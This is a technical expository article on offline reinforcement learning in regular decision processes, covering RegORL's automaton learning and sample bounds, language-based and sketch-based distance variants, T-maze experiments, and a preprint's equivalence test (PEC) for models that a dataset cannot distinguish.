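*Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (Cipollone, Jonsson and colleagues, 2023) gave the first offline algorithm for RDPs with a bound on the data it needs. Every episode has H steps, and rewards are undiscounted and lie between 0 and 1. The learner knows the possible actions, observations and rewards, but neither the automaton nor the behaviour policy. The goal is a PAC guarantee for the expected total reward.

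Their algorithm, RegORL, has four stages:

1. Split the episodes into two halves.
2. Learn the automaton from the first half with AdaCT-H, a version of the PDFA learner behind the 2021 online method.
3. Run the second half through this automaton, and replace each observation with the automaton state it leads to.
4. Give the rewritten episodes to any offline learner for ordinary MDPs. The automaton turns the resulting policy into one that acts on histories.

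AdaCT-H builds the automaton one time step at a time, so each automaton state belongs to a single step. The slot machine whose arms swap after every win therefore needs two states for every pull, not two in total. Suppose we have 10,000 episodes of five pulls each, from a player who picks arms at random. Leave the rewards aside, since the wins already appear as observations. After the first pull there are four kinds of history, with these expected numbers:

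| First pull | Episodes | Next pull is "arm 0, win" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| arm 0, win | 4,500 | 10% | new state |
| arm 1, loss | 4,000 | 45% | new state |
| arm 1, win | 1,000 | 10% | merge with the first |
| arm 0, loss | 500 | 45% | merge with the second |

The most common history always becomes a state. AdaCT-H then compares each remaining history with the states it already has. It treats two sets of m₁ and m₂ continuations as different if the frequencies of some opening sequence differ by at least

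√( 2 ln(8(ARO)^ℓ/δ′) / min(m₁, m₂) )

where A, R and O are the numbers of actions, rewards and observations, ℓ is the number of steps left, and δ′ is the error probability allowed for one test. With δ′ = 0.001, the threshold is about 0.24 for the smallest set in the table and lower for the others. The true difference of 0.35 is therefore large enough to detect.

After stage 3, the data look exactly like episodes from an MDP whose states are the automaton states. These episodes come from the half of the data that was not used to learn the automaton, so they are independent of the sampling errors that affected it.

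The method assumes that the behaviour policy is regular in the narrower sense, meaning that its choices depend only on the automaton state. If the player instead tends to repeat the last arm, the player's next choices differ after "arm 0, win" and "arm 1, win", even though the machine is in the same state. AdaCT-H compares whole continuations, including the actions, so it would assign the two histories to different states. The learned automaton would then track the player's last arm as well as the machine's state, and learning it would take more data.

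### How much data RegORL needs

The bounds depend on three properties of the data:

- The distinguishability µ₀ is the same as for the 2021 online method, except that it compares only automaton states at the same step and the behaviour policy takes the place of random play.
- The minimal occupancy d_min is the smallest non-zero probability that an episode contains a given automaton state, action and observation at a given step.
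- The concentrability C* compares the behaviour policy with an optimal one. For each step, automaton state and action, we divide the optimal policy's probability of being in that state and taking that action by the behaviour policy's. C* is the largest of these ratios.

On the five-pull slot machine, C* is about 3.3 for a player who picks arms at random. It is about 100 for a player who picks arm 0 on 99% of pulls, and infinite for one who never pulls arm 1.

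According to the published theorem, AdaCT-H finds the smallest correct automaton, with Q states, with probability at least 1 − δ if it receives at least

21 ln(8QAO/δ) · √(H ln(2ARO)) / (d_min µ₀)

episodes. RegORL as a whole needs twice the larger of this number (with δ/2 in place of δ) and the number that the MDP learner needs. For one existing MDP learner, the latter is of order H³QC*/ε². If the user doesn't know Q, the worst case 2(AO)^H can replace it inside the logarithm, which adds only a factor of order H.

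The dependence on µ₀ in the first bound can't be right. Suppose that the first observation is 0 or 1 with equal probability, that the agent then picks one of two actions at random, and that the next observation is 1 with probability 0.501 if the first was 0 and 0.499 if it was 1. Then µ₀ = 0.001, and for δ = 0.05 the bound is about 2 million episodes. With that many episodes, each of the two states has about a million continuations, and the test's threshold is about 0.0045. The true difference is far below that, so AdaCT-H almost certainly merges the two states when it should keep them separate.

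The mistake is in the last part of the proof, which *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* (Deb, Cipollone and colleagues, 2024) repeats for its own theorems. The test needs on the order of 1/µ₀² continuations for each state. The proof includes this number in a condition on how accurately the data estimate each state's occupancy, but doesn't require enough episodes to supply that many continuations. Adding this requirement gives a bound of order H/(d_min µ₀²), ignoring logarithms. The correction hardly matters for the five-pull slot machine, because µ₀ is 0.35 and both versions require somewhat under 100,000 episodes. In the example with 0.501 and 0.499, it raises the required number from 2 million to more than a billion.

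A single rare state can make d_min very small even if no good policy visits it. Cipollone and colleagues therefore give a second version that reconstructs only the states that are reasonably likely under the behaviour policy. Its published bound is of order H^(3/2) · QAOC*/(εµ₀), which depends on C* instead of d_min.

They also prove a lower bound. For some RDPs, any algorithm that receives fewer than the order of

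H/µ₀ + C*H²/ε²

episodes fails to find an ε-optimal policy with probability at least ¼. In these RDPs, the first observation sends the agent either to a two-armed bandit or to a noisy parity task like the one in the 2021 paper. The µ₀ in this bound adds up the differences over all traces instead of taking the largest, so it is at least as large as the µ₀ in the upper bound.

The first term was meant to account for the data needed to learn the memory, but it has little effect on the bound. The theorem assumes that C* ≥ 2 and ε ≤ Hµ₀/64, which makes the second term at least 8,192/µ₀². Constants aside, the first term exceeds the second only if episodes are longer than 8,192/µ₀ steps.

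### The T-maze

Bram Bakker introduced the T-maze in 2001 to test neural networks with long-term memory. An early cue indicates which way the agent should turn at the junction. The 2024 version by Deb and colleagues has a corridor of ten cells, followed by the junction and two end cells. All corridor cells after the first look the same. The agent can move in four directions, and earns 4 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one.

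The automaton has two states for an agent in the sixth cell, one for each position of the goal. Any continuation is equally likely from both, unless the agent returns to the start and sees the cue again, or reaches an end cell. The shortest way to tell the states apart is to walk five cells west to the start. An agent that moves at random takes these five steps with probability 4⁻⁵ ≈ 0.001, and no other trace separates the states better. Deb and colleagues give 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016, which would fit a choice between two actions. In a corridor of 30 cells, an agent in the middle is 15 cells from the start, and the distance between the two states falls to about 10⁻⁹.

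The distance is so small because it is measured on one trace at a time. Very many traces lead back to the start and reveal the cue, but each is very unlikely. If an episode is long and ends only when the agent enters an end cell, the agent in the sixth cell returns to the start with probability 11/21 ≈ 0.52, so the two states differ greatly in what the agent is likely to see.

A better behaviour policy would solve the problem in this version of the maze. If the agent always walks straight to the junction and then turns north or south at random, the trace that ends with "north, reward 4" has probability ½ from one state and 0 from the other. This would not solve the problem in the 2025 version by Deb and colleagues, where the corridor observations are random. Walking straight to the junction then produces nine random observations, so every complete trace has probability at most 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.001,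 even though the agent always finds out where the goal is. Deb and colleagues prove that µ₀ can be as small as about 2^(−H), so the number of episodes RegORL needs can grow exponentially with episode length.

### Comparing sets of traces

Deb and colleagues' solution is to compare the probabilities of sets of traces. Given a collection 𝒳 of languages, each of them a set of traces, they define the distance between two distributions p and p′ over continuations as

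L(p, p′) = max |p(X) − p′(X)|, taken over all X in 𝒳

If each language contains a single trace, this is the largest difference in any one trace's probability. If 𝒳 contains every possible language, it is the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability. In the T-maze, the useful language contains all continuations that include the cue for "north". Its probability from the sixth cell is about 0.52 if the goal is north and 0 if it is south.

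A test that uses a collection of languages can need far fewer continuations than one that compares single traces. Suppose that 200 steps are left, there are four actions, four observations and two rewards, and each test may fail with probability 0.001. According to the conditions in the proofs, a test that compares single traces needs about 6 billion continuations from each of the two states, while a test with the simplest collection of languages, which here has 36 members, needs about 360.

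The collections 𝒳ᵢ,ⱼ,ₖ form a hierarchy with three dimensions:

- The index i controls how much of a single step a pattern can specify. At i = 1 it specifies one action, one reward or one feature of the observation. From i = 2 on, it can also combine them, as in "north and a reward of 4".
- The index j is the largest number of patterns that a language can require in a given order.
- The index k controls how far the resulting languages can be combined with "and" and "or".

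In the 2024 version, a language can also require a pattern at the first or last step, or one pattern immediately after another. The 2025 version simplifies this by always allowing arbitrary steps in between. Larger collections can separate more states, and the highest levels are at least as good as the original distance. The number of samples grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. However, the program has to check every language, and there can be exponentially many at the higher levels.

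The published bound is of order 1/(d_min µ₀), where µ₀ is now the distinguishability under the new distance. Its proof has the same gap as RegORL's, so the dependence on µ₀ should again be 1/µ₀². The exponential gain in long T-maze episodes remains after this correction.

### Choosing the languages

The user must supply the collection of languages in advance, and the guarantee holds only if every two different automaton states at the same step differ on at least one of the languages. The user therefore needs to know how the domain's observations break down into features and roughly what kind of event reveals the hidden memory.

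The T-maze shows how easily a collection of languages can be too small. Suppose that the agent is at the junction with one action left, picks a direction at random, and sees the same thing in both end cells. Whether the goal is north or south, the agent goes north with probability ¼ and earns the reward with probability ¼. No language in 𝒳₁,₁,₁ separates the two states, so the algorithm merges them and the final policy has to guess. The language "north and a reward of 4", which first appears at i = 2, has probability ¼ if the goal is north and 0 if it is south. The wrong merge produces no warning, because under the smaller collection the two states are indistinguishable from one.

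Deb and colleagues used 𝒳₁,₁,₁ in their T-maze experiment and still found the optimal policy. Something in their data or implementation presumably broke the symmetry. For example, a behaviour policy that turns north more often than south would break it.

The new distance also doesn't help with coverage. If an episode in the ten-cell maze lasts only 12 steps, a random agent almost never reaches the goal, and C* for a policy that walks straight there is 4¹¹, or about 4.2 million. In these episodes, an agent that reaches the sixth cell as early as possible has only about a 0.007 probability of returning to the start, so even the language distance is small. The exponential gain requires either episodes long enough for a random agent to find the cue or a behaviour policy that steers the agent to the junction.

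### Counting with less memory

Deb and colleagues' second change keeps the original distance but stores the counts in a Count-Min-Sketch, a data structure that Graham Cormode and S. Muthukrishnan published in 2005. The sketch is a small table of counters. Each row has its own hash function, which assigns every possible trace to one counter in that row. Whenever a trace occurs, the program adds 1 to its counter in each row. To look up a trace's count, the program takes the smallest of its counters. This estimate is never too low, because other traces that share a counter can only increase it. It is too high only if, in every row, the trace shares its counter with another trace that occurred.

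With ⌈e/η⌉ columns and ⌈ln(1/κ)⌉ rows, the estimated frequency is too high by more than η with probability at most κ. For η = κ = 0.01, this takes 272 columns and 5 rows, or 1,360 counters, no matter how many traces are possible. To keep the guarantee for the whole algorithm, Deb and colleagues let the number of columns grow with the square root of the sample size and the number of rows grow linearly with the remaining steps. They also double the test's threshold, which requires about four times as many continuations.

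The sketch saves memory but not time, because the program still has to check every possible continuation to find the largest difference. It also can't simply be combined with the language distance, because one trace can belong to many languages. The frequencies can then add up to much more than 1, and the error analysis no longer applies.

### Experiments

Deb and colleagues compared both methods with FlexFringe, an automaton learner whose heuristics make it fast but come without a guarantee. Besides the T-maze and the enemy corridor from the 2021 paper, they used three partially observable tasks. In the cookie domain, pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms that the agent can't see from where it is. The agent has to remember whether it has pressed the button and which rooms it has checked since. In the cheese maze and the mini-hall, several positions look alike. Each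 entry below gives the average reward, with the number of automaton states in brackets:

| Task | Steps | FlexFringe | Count-Min-Sketch | Languages 𝒳₁,₁,₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 5 | 1.0 (11) | 1.0 (11) | 1.0 (11) |
| T-maze | 5 | 0.0 (29) | 4.0 (104) | 4.0 (18) |
| Cookie | 9 | 1.0 (220) | 1.0 (116) | 1.0 (91) |
| Cheese maze | 6 | 0.69 (669) | 0.40 (1,158) | 0.81 (326) |
| Mini-hall | 15 | 0.33 (897) | none within 1,800 s | 0.91 (5,134) |

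The language method earned the highest reward, or tied for it, in every task. It was faster than FlexFringe in every task except the T-maze, with times between 0.01 and 24 seconds. The sketch took 207 seconds on the cheese maze and ran out of time on the mini-hall.

These episodes are so short that they only allow a T-maze with a corridor of at most four cells. At that length even the original distance is not yet very small, and the sketch, which uses that distance, also solved the task. The experiments therefore show that the simplest languages work well on small problems, but they don't test the exponential advantage in long corridors. Deb and colleagues report that FlexFringe does better than their method in the cheese maze when episodes get longer. FlexFringe can learn automata with cycles, while AdaCT-H needs new states for every step.

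### Models that no amount of data can separate

All these bounds assume that µ₀ is greater than zero. In an October 2026 preprint, Murjani and Patel study the case where the behaviour policy never produces the evidence needed to distinguish two models. They call two RDPs equivalent under a policy if both assign the same probability to the observations in every history the policy can produce.

If two models always give the observed data the same probability, the data can't be used to tell which model is right. A Bayesian who starts with odds of 3 to 1 between them multiplies those odds by the ratio of the two probabilities. This ratio is always 1, so the odds are still 3 to 1 after a million episodes, which from the outside looks the same as learning very slowly.

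It might seem that a policy avoids the problem if it visits every automaton state. Murjani and Patel refute this with a T-maze reduced to two actions, "wait" and "run", and two observations, "left" and "right". They compare two models:

- In the cue model, the first observation is left or right with equal probability, and the automaton remembers it. From then on, waiting produces a random observation and running produces the remembered one.
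- The blind model has a single state, and every observation is random whatever the agent does.

If the behaviour policy always waits, each observation is left or right with probability ½ in both models. Every history of n steps then has probability 2⁻ⁿ in both, so the models are equivalent under this policy. Yet in the cue model the policy reaches each of the two remembering states with probability ½, so it misses no state. Running once in either of these states would separate the models, but the policy never runs. If the agent waits, sees "left", runs and sees "right", the cue model gives these observations probability ½ · 0 = 0 and the blind model gives them ½ · ½ = ¼.

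### Testing for equivalence

Checking equivalence directly would mean comparing the two models on every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. Murjani and Patel's algorithm, PEC, runs the two automata side by side instead:

1. Start with the pair of initial automaton states.
2. For each action that the policy can take, compare the two models' probabilities for the next observation. If they differ, stop and report this pair of states and this action.
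3. Otherwise, move both automata along every possible action and observation, and put any new pairs in a queue.
4. Repeat with the next pair in the queue. If none is left, the models are equivalent under the policy.

The small T-maze has only three pairs because the blind model has one state. If the policy always waits, the models agree at all three pairs, and PEC certifies that they are equivalent. If the policy may also run, PEC finds that the models disagree after the first cue and identifies running after that cue as the missing experiment.

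To see why the test is correct, suppose the policy can produce a history to which the two models give different probabilities. In the shortest such history, the probabilities are equal and nonzero before the last step, so the models must disagree about the last observation, and PEC finds this pair. Conversely, if the policy can reach a pair where the models disagree and take the relevant action, their probabilities are equal up to the first such point and differ for some observation right after it.

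PEC visits each pair of states at most once, so its running time grows as |Q| · |Q′| · |A| · |O|, where Q and Q′ are the two sets of automaton states. The running time doesn't depend on episode length. PEC took 4.65 seconds to certify two models with 1,001,000 pairs of states. On 3,700 smaller pairs of models (2,500 random and 1,200 built to be equivalent), its result always matched that of checking every history up to a fixed length.

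The simple version assumes that the policy can take the same actions after every history. This excludes Murjani and Patel's motivating example, a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after each late delivery on it. The records contain many shipments on the route and many late deliveries, but never a shipment right after a late one, so they can't show whether lateness persists. PEC can handle such a planner if a finite automaton describes when each action is possible. That automaton becomes a third component of the search and multiplies the running time by its number of states.

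### How often the assumption fails

Murjani and Patel computed RegORL's µ₀ exactly for four small environments, first under a behaviour policy and then under one that also takes the missing action:

| Environment | Behaviour policy | µ₀ | µ₀ with the missing action |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-maze | always waits | 0 | 1/2 |
| Rotating slot machine | always pulls arm 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Slot machine with a secret sequence | never pulls arm 2 | 0 | 1/24 |
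| Rotating maze | never moves | no two states to compare | 9/256 |

The assumption that µ₀ is positive fails in the first three environments. It holds trivially in the rotating maze, because the policy reaches only one automaton state at each step, but PEC again finds two models that the data can't distinguish.

These failures are weak evidence of how common the problem is, because the policies used in the preprint leave out an action. All four also violate RegORL's other assumption, that the behaviour policy takes every action in every automaton state with positive probability. A policy that satisfies this assumption can produce any trace on which two states differ, so µ₀ is positive as long as different automaton states lead to different predictions. The slot machine failure also depends on changing the machine's original probabilities, under which repeatedly pulling arm 0 would easily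 separate the states.

The results are more useful as a warning that coverage is hard to check. An analyst can count how often each action occurs in a dataset, but not how often it occurs in each automaton state, because the states are hidden. In the freight records, every action and event is common, and only the combination is missing.

Finding the missing combination can require a planned experiment. In the slot machine with the secret sequence, the player has to pull arm 1 and then arm 2. Always pulling arm 2 teaches the player no more than never pulling it, and planning only one step ahead reveals no benefit from either pull. In the four small environments, random exploration provided about as much evidence as the planned experiments. But in a corridor where the agent has to make d correct choices between two actions, random exploration succeeds with probability about 2⁻ᵈ.

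PEC can't certify a dataset on its own, since it needs two fully specified models to compare. Computing whether µ₀ is positive requires the true RDP, which an offline learner doesn't have. If the models' probabilities are estimates, they almost never agree exactly, so PEC has to ignore small differences. This works only if every estimate is accurate to within a quarter of the smallest real difference. Whether a dataset singles out one model among all RDPs of a given size remains an open question. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed. The result about unchanging odds and the T-maze example have been verified with the proof assistant Lean, but the proof that PEC's test is correct has not.
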